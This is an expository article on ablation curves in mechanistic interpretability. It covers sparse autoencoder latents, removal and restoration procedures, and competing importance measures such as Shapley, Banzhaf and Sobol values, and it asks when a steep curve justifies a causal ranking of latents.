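# Ablation Curves as Evidence for a Causal Ranking of Latent Features

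## How a degradation curve is made

A degradation curve, or ablation curve, plots how a neural network's output changes as researchers remove more and more parts of its internal computation. In much current work those parts are latents, units that an auxiliary network learns from the main network's internal states. Researchers score every latent for its influence on the output, remove the latents in order from highest score to lowest, and plot how much the output degrades. Such plots are common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually present them as evidence for the scores, reasoning that if the output degrades sharply after a few removals, the scores must have put the important latents first.

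### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the activation, which typically has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Most of the work described here uses activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its result. After the last layer, the model assigns each possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

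Single neurons, meaning single coordinates of an activation, are awkward units to remove because one neuron often responds to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out one hypothesised cause, superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons and so gives each property a direction in activation space that runs across many neurons.

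A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of latent activations $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

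ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the size of $f$, which pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token. Gao and colleagues' own variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of one latent, so the activation splits into

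$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, whatever the SAE failed to capture. Many papers call the latents "features". Strictly, a feature is the property that a latent seems to represent, such as a plural subject, and the latent is only the learned unit.

There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, the SAE found more than 4,000 latents in a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

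The error term is large enough to matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced the true activation in GPT-4 with the reconstruction, the model's loss rose to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) puts the error at 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small research model. An ablation experiment on latents therefore normally adds $\varepsilon$ back unchanged, so that any damage comes from the missing latents and not from the SAE's inaccuracy.

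Marks and colleagues also gave a seemingly strong argument for using latents rather than neurons. On a subject–verb agreement task, fewer than 100 nodes (latents and error terms) accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. That gap has since shrunk considerably. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the gap depended largely on where one reads the neurons. Inside the MLP, the feed-forward part of each layer, the necessary set was about a hundred times smaller than at the MLP's output. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also found SAE latents no better than neurons for locating the variables a model computes with. Latents remain a standard unit of study,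 but a degradation curve is made the same way for neurons.

### Removing a latent

To ablate latent $a$, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation and let the rest of the model run on the result:

$$\tilde h = h - f_a\, d_a$$

On a token where the latent is inactive, $f_a$ is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. For a set $S$ of latents, the edit subtracts the sum of their contributions, $\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, as in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). An experiment can make the edit at the last token only, as that paper does, or at every position except the first, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) does.

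Subtracting the whole contribution amounts to setting the latent to zero. More generally one can set it to a reference value $r_a$, which gives $\tilde h = h - (f_a - r_a)\, d_a$. Three choices are common:

- Zero ablation sets $r_a = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $r_a$ to the latent's average activation over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets $r_a$ to the latent's activation on another input, drawn at random.

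Removing a latent does not always harm the model's performance. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Zero-ablating one latent raised that probability to 0.403. They picked the example after the fact, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a latent can lower the probability of the model's answer.

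### Measuring the output

The vertical axis needs a single number, and three kinds are usual.

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. For a model judging statements, Tiwari and colleagues use $\text{logit}(\textit{True}) - \text{logit}(\textit{False})$. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues compare the logits of the singular and plural forms of the same verb. The difference can be positive or negative, and it doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens.

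Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole next-token distribution before ablation, $p$, with the distribution afterwards, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, whether the model moved toward the right answer or away from it.

Task loss measures how badly the model performs its task. For next-token prediction, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

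### From scores to a curve

With those pieces in place the procedure is short.

1. Score every latent. The score may be its average activation, an estimate from gradients (how fast the output changes as the latent changes), or the measured effect of removing it alone.
2. Sort the latents by score, highest first. Call the order $\pi$, so that $\pi(1)$ is the top latent.
3. Remove $\pi(1)$ and run the model on a set of prompts. Then remove $\pi(1)$ and $\pi(2)$ together and run it again, and so on. A latent that has gone stays out.
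4. Record the output measure after each removal, averaged over the prompts.
5. Take the area, if a single summary number is wanted.

Write $S_n = \{\pi(1), \dots, \pi(n)\}$ for the first $n$ latents and $m_S(x)$ for the output measure on prompt $x$ with the set $S$ removed, so that $m_\varnothing(x)$ belongs to the intact model. The curve and its area over $N$ latents are then

$$D(n) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m_\varnothing(x) - m_{S_n}(x)\big], \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(n)$$

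For KL divergence and loss, which rise with damage, the sign flips. Some papers instead plot the raw output, which falls as latents are removed, and report the area under that curve, so a smaller area is better. With the same averaging, that area and $A$ add up to the intact model's output, so the two conventions carry the same information. The step from $D(n-1)$ to $D(n)$ is the added damage from removing the $n$th latent after the $n-1$ ranked above it. The curve shows the effect of removing a latent from the intact model only for the first latent.

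Two toy models from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, make the arithmetic concrete. (AOPC, area over the perturbation curve, is the older name for $A$.) Each model is a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights, in order of size, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in model A, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in model B. Setting inputs to zero in order of weight gives these total drops:

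| Inputs removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both rankings are perfect by construction, but the areas differ because model B relies on fewer inputs. No ranking could give model A an area above 0.75. The area depends on both how concentrated the computation is and how good the ranking is, so comparing areas between models can't separate the two.

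The scores are not used after step 2, only their order. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) illustrated this for image classifiers in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They rescaled one set of scores until it looked completely different, kept the order the same, and got the same area each time. If a method scores one latent ten times as high as the next, the curve does not test the factor of ten.

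Experiments rarely remove latents one at a time, because there are too many. With an SAE at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports between 10,700 and 31,100 latents with a nonzero score on a single example. Researchers therefore measure at a handful of set sizes and join the points. Tiwari and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They selected latents that ranked high on two scores, one based on the gradient of the model's answer and the other on alignment with a probe (a linear classifier that predicts truthfulness from the activations). Removing 16 of these latents flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing the same number of random latents flipped about 1%. Beyond roughly 96 latents, the flip rate fell again because the lowest-ranked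 latents in the set pushed the answer the other way.

### Adding latents back

The reverse procedure starts with every latent ablated and restores them, highest score first. A good order should bring the output back quickly. Researchers who study circuits, small subsets of a model's parts that suffice for a task, generally rescale the result. If $L$ is the set of all latents and $K$ the set they keep, then

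$$F(K) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[m_{L \setminus K}(x) - m_L(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[m_\varnothing(x) - m_L(x)]}$$

is 0 when keeping $K$ achieves nothing and 1 when it restores the full model's output. Marks and colleagues call this number the faithfulness of the circuit. They and Arora and colleagues also plot the same ratio with $K$ removed and everything else kept, which is an ordinary degradation curve on a different scale. Mueller and colleagues take two areas from the restoration curve of a circuit: the area under it, which rewards finding parts that help performance, and the area between it and the line at 1, which rewards matching the model, mistakes included.

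Keeping the top $n$ latents and removing the rest leaves the model in the same state as removing the $N - n$ lowest latents, provided the reference values are the same. The restoration curve is therefore the lowest-first removal curve read backwards. Edin and colleagues use the lowest-first removal curve and call its area sufficiency; they call the area for highest-first removal comprehensiveness. Highest-first removal takes the top latents out of an intact model, whereas restoration adds them to a model stripped of every latent. That stripped model is far from normal use, which is why *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, favours removal.

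### Where the method came from

The technique predates SAEs, and the early results described here concern image classifiers of the time. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted an objective test for heatmaps, which mark the regions of an image that supposedly drove a classification. They replaced 9×9-pixel regions with random values, most relevant region first, and tracked the classifier's score over the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They compared three heatmap methods with a random order on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the largest area above the curve, meaning the largest average drop in score, on all three datasets. On one dataset, the heatmap built from plain gradients did worse than the random order.

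Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, named the two directions deletion and insertion and described them as "causal metrics". They reasoned that "removal of the 'cause' will force the base model to change its decision", so they took a sharp drop to indicate a more causal explanation. They were also wary of what replaces a removed pixel. An oval patch revealed on a blank canvas can look like a balloon to the classifier, so they started insertion from a blurred copy of the image.

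Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) moved degradation curves from pixels to learned units in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They decomposed the activations of image classifiers into concepts, each a direction in activation space, and showed that SAEs and several older techniques solve versions of one dictionary-learning problem. Their C-Deletion metric sets concept coordinates to zero in decreasing order of importance and takes the area under the output curve, and they proved that certain importance scores are optimal for it in a network's penultimate layer. They ran the rest of the network on the reconstruction alone, whereas most later work on SAEs adds the error term back.

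Apart from that error term, C-Deletion is the same procedure that researchers now apply to the latents of language models, and Petsiuk and colleagues' causal reading of a sharp drop is still in use. A steep curve shows that removing the top-ranked latents together does a lot of damage. On the causal reading, each latent also matters more than the next one on the list, the third more than the fourth and the fortieth more than the forty-first. Does a well-behaved curve show that the latents are ranked by causal importance?

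## What it can mean for one latent to matter more than another

An ablation curve can confirm a ranking by causal importance only if "causal importance" refers to a specific quantity. Researchers use the phrase for several quantities, and the choice among them can reverse a ranking.

### Three latents and their marginal effects

A toy model has three latents, A, B and C, each either on or off. Its output measure starts at 0, increases by 10 if at least one of A and B is on, and increases by 3 if C is on. On this prompt all three are on, so the output measure is 13.

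For a set $S$ of removed latents, write $\Delta(S)$ for the damage. The marginal effect of a latent $a$, written $\Delta(a \mid S)$, is the further damage from removing $a$ when $S$ has already gone:

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m_\varnothing(x) - m_S(x)\big], \qquad \Delta(a \mid S) = \Delta(S \cup \{a\}) - \Delta(S)$$

In a model with $N$ latents, each latent has $2^{N-1}$ marginal effects, one for each set of other latents that might already be missing. C's four effects are all 3. A's are 0 with nothing else missing, 0 with C missing, 10 with B missing, and 10 with both missing. B's are the same as A's, with the roles of A and B swapped. Most definitions of importance reduce such a list to one number.

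The single-ablation effect, $\Delta(a \mid \varnothing)$, keeps only the first entry. It is 0 for A and B, and 3 for C. It measures how removing only latent $a$ changes the intact model.

The measure at the other end of the list, $\Delta(a \mid L \setminus \{a\})$, is the damage from removing a latent when it is the only one left. It equals the gain from restoring that latent alone to a model with every latent in $L$ removed. A and B now score 10 each and C still scores 3, so C ranks first when the other latents are present and last when they are absent.

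C's effect is the same everywhere because it is additive. Removing a set that includes C has an effect equal to C's own effect plus the effect of removing the rest. The effects of A and B are not additive, and any departure from additivity is an interaction. If every latent behaved like C, the definitions would all give the same result.

### Averaging over what else is missing

Neither end of the list is an obviously fair way to treat A and B, which between them supply 10 of the 13 points. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a latent's marginal effect over every order in which one could remove the latents. If $P_a(\pi)$ is the set that goes before $a$ in the order $\pi$, then

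$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi} \Delta\big(a \mid P_a(\pi)\big) = \sum_{S \subseteq L \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\, \Delta(a \mid S)$$

A is removed after B in half of all orders, and removing it then has an effect of 10. In the other half, removing it has no effect. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 5, while C's is 3. C ranks above A and B by single-ablation effect but below both by Shapley value.

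The Shapley value is the same whether latents are removed or restored, because reversing an order of removals gives restorations with effects of the same size. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) defines it in terms of restoring, with formulas that apply to SAE latents as well as ordinary input variables.

The Shapley value divides a total effect among the units that produced it. Much of its appeal is that it is the only measure with all four properties that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists. The values add up to the total effect. A unit that never changes the output gets zero, and two units that always contribute equally get equal values. If the output is a sum of two quantities, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two.

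The Banzhaf value takes a plain average over subsets instead:

$$\beta_a = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq L \setminus \{a\}} \Delta(a \mid S)$$

The Banzhaf value is the expected damage from removing $a$ when a coin flip decides whether each other latent is present. For A, B and C the values are again 5, 5 and 3, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ when there are three interchangeable latents. Suppose each of the three could supply the 10 alone. Each is the last of the three to be removed in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 3.33. The other two are both missing in only a quarter of all subsets, so its Banzhaf value is 2.5. C's value is still 3, so each of the three ranks above C by Shapley value and below it by Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf values also add up to only 10.5, although removing every latent causes damage of 13.

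Database researchers faced the same choice when measuring how much one record contributes to a query's answer. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) shows that a measure already used in the field, called "causal effect", is the Banzhaf value. The paper favours the Shapley value but notes that there is still no justification for choosing either measure over the other.

### Sensitivity to random switching

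The total Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs make a model's output vary. Switch every latent on or off at random, so that the output $Y$ varies. The index is the share of that variance which remains, on average, after fixing every latent except $a$:

$$T_a = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all latents except } a)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

CRAFT, one of the image methods that Fel and colleagues fit into their framework, ranks concepts this way, but it multiplies each concept by a random factor between 0 and 1 instead of switching it on or off.

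If each switch is a fair coin flip, the output takes two equally likely values that differ by the marginal effect $\Delta(a \mid S)$, so the variance inside the expectation is $\Delta(a \mid S)^2/4$. The index is therefore proportional to the mean squared marginal effect over the same subsets that the Banzhaf value uses. Squaring favours a latent with a few large effects over one with many moderate effects. It also removes the sign, so a latent that opposes the model's answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

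In the example the output's variance is 21. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the standard way to split such a variance when the inputs are independent, with one piece for each input and one for each interacting group. A and B contribute 6.25 each, C contributes 2.25, and the interaction between A and B contributes another 6.25. The total index for A includes the interaction, so it is 12.5/21, or 0.60. B's is the same, and C's is 0.11. These add up to about 1.3 because the interaction is counted for both A and B. Leaving the interaction out gives the first-order indices, which are 0.30 each for A and B, and the sum over all three inputs falls to 0.70. Splitting the interaction equally between A and B applies Shapley's rule to variance instead of output and gives them 0.45 each.

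### Importance as what one cannot ablate

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, start from a different question: which units can one ablate on a given input, in any combination and by any amount, without changing the output? Their units are pieces of a network's weight matrices, not latents, but the definition carries over. Each unit $i$ has an importance $g_i$ between 0 and 1. A mask multiplies the unit by

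$$m_i = g_i + (1 - g_i)\, r_i, \qquad r_i \in [0, 1]$$

and the output has to stay approximately the same for every possible choice of all the $r_i$ together. A unit with $g_i = 1$ has to stay whole. A unit with $g_i = 0$ can shrink or disappear, whatever happens to the other removable units. The aim is to find the smallest importances that pass this test.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires every subset that includes the important units to be sufficient for the output. This is stricter than requiring that all the unimportant units can be removed together. Two units might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone does damage. Under the stricter condition, both are important.

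In the three-latent model, C is important by this definition because the output drops without it. Removing both A and B lowers the output by 10, so they can't both be unimportant, but either one can be unimportant as long as the other stays. That leaves two equally small sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the definition doesn't favor either. Neither set gives much of a ranking. If the output has to stay at 13, C is exactly as important as A, even though C contributes 3 points and A, with B removed, contributes 10.

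Zheng and Raskutti also address redundancy, but they replace Shapley's average with a minimum. A unit scores above 0 only if it contributes something regardless of which other units are available, so A and B score 0 and C scores 3. They illustrate their objection to averages with an example in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing to a prediction, but their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for $X_3$.

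### When the output needs both latents

If we change "or" to "and", A and B add 10 to the output only if both are on, and C still adds 3. Removing A, B, or both lowers the output by 10. The two single-ablation effects add up to twice the joint effect, whereas in the first model they added up to zero.

| Measure | A and B (each), either one suffices | A and B (each), both needed | C, in both models |
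|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Gain from restoring it alone | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Banzhaf value | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total Sobol index, fair coins | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Minimum marginal effect | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last four measures give the two models identical scores, yet removing A changes nothing in one model and causes a 10-point drop in the other. A Shapley value of 5 is a share of credit, and it's a poor guide to the effect of any particular removal.

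The bottom row also shows a limit of the minimum. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum is zero exactly when the single-ablation effect is zero, provided that a unit that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. The "and" model violates this condition, because A adds nothing by itself but adds 10 once B is present. For SAE latents, they derive the condition from the assumption that a latent adds nothing to the output only if restoring it leaves the model's internal representation unchanged. This is a strong assumption, because a latent that affects the output only alongside a partner still changes the representation when the partner is missing.

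The top two rows of the table correspond to necessity and sufficiency. The single-ablation effect measures how much the output depends on a latent when everything else is in place, and the gain from restoring it alone measures how far the latent suffices without the others. Highest-first removal and restoration apply the same two tests to groups of latents. A group can be necessary even when none of its members is, as with A and B in the first model.

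### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers would call the 10 points in the first model overdetermined, meaning that they had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, fails in such cases. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, uses the example of Jane and Julie, who each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Neither dose was necessary, yet both women seem to have caused his death.

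Legal theorists have a less strict rule, the NESS test, by which a cause is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. It gives the right answer for the two lethal doses. But if Julie gives a whole dose and Jane gives 99% of one, every sufficient set includes Julie's dose, which is enough without Jane's, so Jane's doesn't count as a cause. Dyrkolbotn concludes that it's better to think of causes as contributions, which leaves open how to measure a contribution.

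In preemption, one cause blocks another that would otherwise have produced the same effect. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock arrives, her rock caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken anyway.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that both patterns make interpretability methods miss causes, because most of these methods are versions of the but-for test, in which researchers change a component and see whether the output changes. If two neurons each drive a third up to a plateau, removing either barely lowers the third's activation, so a search that tests one component at a time may discard both. His example of preemption is backup heads, which are attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that take over when researchers disable another head. According to Mueller, simple ablation finds the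 head that originally produced the effect, but finds the backup only after that head is disabled.

That holds only if the backup is partial. Let B be a latent that contributes nothing while A is on. If B restores 7 of the 10 points when A is removed, A's single-ablation effect is 3 and B's is 0, which fits Mueller's description. If B restores all 10, both effects are 0, and single ablation detects neither latent. The model then gives the same output as the original "or" model under every combination of removals, so no measure computed from those outputs can distinguish a backup from an equal contributor. The Shapley value still splits the credit 5 and 5, although A contributes all 10 points when nothing is removed. To distinguish the cases, one has to check inside the model whether B's contribution rises when A is removed.

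Mueller recommends removing components in combination, perhaps with a greedy search, since there are too many combinations to try them all. He also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, not just ablating them where they are active. Activating them would detect both A and B in the "or" model, because switching either one on when the other is off adds 10 points.

When Mueller wrote, it was an open question how often networks are built this way. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add, which leaves each one detectable. He still did not dismiss the missed causes as a small loss, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

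The same paper also points out that a latent can matter to another latent without mattering to the output, because causal dependence isn't always transitive. If a boulder rolls toward a hiker and the hiker ducks because of it, ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had stayed put. Mueller took a latent in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, and traced what drives that latent's activation instead of what drives the output. He found latents for specific numbers, for sequences of numbers and for increasing sequences, some of which were missing from the circuit that Marks and colleagues had built around the output. A ranking by effect on the output can put latents like these near the bottom.

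### Whether causes have shares at all

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) objects to dividing up an effect among interacting causes, arguing that it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them. If two men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was criticizing the practice of splitting human traits into genetic and environmental shares. He allowed an exception for additive causes, which would cover latent C. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which cause made more difference.

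Lewontin also objected to dividing up variance instead of the effect itself, because the result describes only the population sampled. The Sobol index has this weakness. If each latent stays on with probability $p$ instead of one half, A's index exceeds C's only when $100(1-p) > 9$, or $p < 0.91$. C therefore ranks higher if the latents are on 95% of the time. The Banzhaf average, reweighted in the same way, becomes $10(1-p)$ for A and stays at 3 for C, so that ranking flips at $p = 0.7$.

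The full table of outputs for every combination of latents doesn't depend on $p$. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the equivalent table, which he called the norm of reaction and which gives the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. The latent table has eight rows for three latents but $2^{10{,}000}$ for 10,000, so some kind of summary is unavoidable.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it settles the shares by convention, but other conventions give different shares. Under the Shapley value's symmetry rule, equal contributors get equal values, so A and B, which always contribute equally, get 5 each. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes a variant that uses only orders in which causes enter before their effects. Under this variant, if A is upstream of B, A gets all 10 points and B gets none.

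Cho and Joseph favour dividing the effect in proportion to what each unit contributes, rather than equally. They compare the two rules on the function $y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001\,x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9 and $x_2$ is independent of both. The shares add up to one under both rules, but Shapley's rule assigns $x_3$ 20% of the variance, because $x_3$ predicts $x_1$ well, while the proportional rule assigns it 0.00005%. Removal experiments mostly avoid this problem, since removing a latent that nothing downstream uses has no effect, however well it correlates with others, but they still need a rule for dividing the effect of a real interaction.

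In the three-latent example, the rival measures produce different orders, so they still disagree even if one ignores the exact shares and wants only a ranking. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of such measures, argues that a degree of responsibility may mean nothing as a number and still rank events by causal relevance.

Philosophers still dispute this. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that has the same structure as the "or" and "and" models. Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other both were needed. Each bullet contributed more to the death in the first version if we judge by sufficiency, but more in the second if we judge by necessity. Sartorio sees no general way to resolve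 this conflict and concludes that causation does not come in degrees.

Illari and colleagues respond that degrees of causation can be useful without being unique. People judge them consistently in experiments. For example, they give each successful member of a cooking team less credit when any one member's success would have been enough. Scientists also face far more causes than they can study and need some way to choose. This is a fair defence of scoring latents, but it gives less support to the claim that a set of latents is ranked by causal importance, made without specifying a measure, because it gives up the idea that there is a single such ranking.

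### Importance and meaning

None of these quantities depends on what a latent represents. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make a model more likely to produce country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two could have almost the same effect. Every measure in the table would then give them almost the same score, although questions from other domains would reveal the difference between them.

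A latent can also have a clear meaning but no importance. In an example from Fel and colleagues, the concept of grass may help describe a classifier's activations on a photo of a St Bernard, even if the classifier doesn't use the grass to recognise the breed. Removing that latent would barely change the classification, even though it detects grass.

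## The argument from curve to ranking, and the case where it holds

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a typical ablation result. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise actions from the latents of a video model, then removed latents, starting with those with the largest probe weights. With one kind of SAE, removing the top 10 cut the probe's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. With a standard SAE, removing the top 50 cut it from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random latents made almost no difference.

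These numbers show that the top latents matter to the probe as a group. To get from a steep curve to a causal ranking of the individual latents, one has to assume five things:

1. Ablating a latent removes its contribution and disturbs nothing else.
2. The effects of removing latents add up, or at least the best sets are nested, meaning that the most damaging set of $n$ latents is always part of the most damaging set of $n+1$.
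3. A wrong order would have given a visibly worse curve.
4. The tokens and prompts in the experiment stand for each latent's effect in general.
5. Each latent is a stable unit and not a product of one particular dictionary.

The conclusion is then supposed to follow: the influence score ranks the latents by causal importance.

Premise 1 can fail even though the edit subtracts exactly what the latent contributed, because later layers then receive an activation that might never occur in normal use, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed an extreme case in text classifiers, where researchers delete words instead of latents. They wrapped a classifier of film reviews in a program that detects deletions. The program returned the original prediction for a whole review, but gave the predicted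 class zero confidence if the words highlighted as important were missing. Deleting the words highlighted by an attention-based method lowered confidence by 0.18 on average without the wrapper and by 0.89 with it, although performance on whole reviews did not change. With the wrapper, deleting even randomly highlighted words lowered confidence by 0.65, more than any real method did without it. Nobody builds such a detector into a language model, so the experiment proves only that a large drop can occur even when the deleted words are unimportant.

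Premise 4 is needed because curves average over prompts. Suppose latent A has an effect of 6 points on the first of two prompts and none on the second, while latent B has no effect on the first and an effect of 5 points on the second. Latent A has the larger average effect, 3 points against 2.5, but only latent B has an effect on the second prompt.

Premise 5 concerns the units themselves. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images and measured how far the directions moved, with lower scores meaning more stable concepts. Across three image classifiers, k-means clustering scored 0.04–0.08, non-negative matrix factorisation 0.14–0.17, and principal component analysis 0.38–0.43. A ranking of concepts from principal component analysis might therefore change with a new sample of images, whatever its curve looks like. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*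 (2026), which uses a toy model with known features, notes another problem. A latent's decoder direction can match a feature even if the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. Ablating that latent changes nothing, however important the feature is.

Premises 2 and 3 are about the arithmetic of curves, so one can work out when they hold.

### When effects add

Take four latents with single-ablation effects of 5, 3, 2 and 1. The intact model's output measure is 11, and removing any set of latents lowers it by the sum of their effects. Here is the output for three orders of removal, with the area taken as the average over the four removals, so that a smaller area means a better order:

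| Order of removal | Intact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 5, 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5.75 |

The sorted order has the smallest area of all 24. To see why, write $w_{\pi(j)}$ for the effect of the latent removed in step $j$. That latent still contributes to the output after each of the first $j-1$ removals, so

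$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (j-1)\, w_{\pi(j)}$$

If a latent comes directly before one with a larger effect, swapping the two reduces the area by the difference between their effects, divided by $N$. Only sorting the latents from largest effect to smallest leaves no such pair. If no two effects are equal, every other order has a larger area, so premise 3 is true.

The sorted curve is also the lowest at every point, since no other $n$ latents have a larger total effect than the top $n$. Each step of the curve is a single-ablation effect, so a latent placed too late in the order produces a larger step than the one before it. The Shapley value and the single-ablation effect agree when effects add, so the ranking tracks both kinds of importance. The argument works in this case, but the curve is unnecessary, because removing each latent once from the intact model would give the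 same numbers.

Fel and colleagues proved that real networks contain such a case. In an image classifier's penultimate layer, the only computation left is a weighted sum. With $w$ for the weights of the class in question, the class's logit is

$$y = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot w) + \text{constant}$$

Setting $f_i$ to zero removes the term $f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$ and leaves the others unchanged. Their Theorem 3.1 states that any score that ranks the latents by these terms gives the best possible curve, for both removal and restoration. Four standard scores do this. Gradient times activation and occlusion (the single-ablation effect) both equal the term exactly. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from zero to the actual activation, is proportional to it. RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the latent, gives half the term plus a constant. The four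 scores therefore produce the same ranking, so degradation curves cannot distinguish them.

The proof treats the choice of $n$ latents as a problem about matroids, where picking the heaviest remaining item each time is guaranteed to produce the heaviest set. So if items don't affect one another, the best $n$ are the $n$ heaviest. Fel and colleagues stress that this holds only in the penultimate layer, because it relies on linearity. They also measured the curves at several depths of ResNet50 and found that the scores became more faithful toward the end, as expected if latents have fewer chances to interact when less computation follows. In most language models, even the last layer doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because a normalisation step comes between it and the logits.

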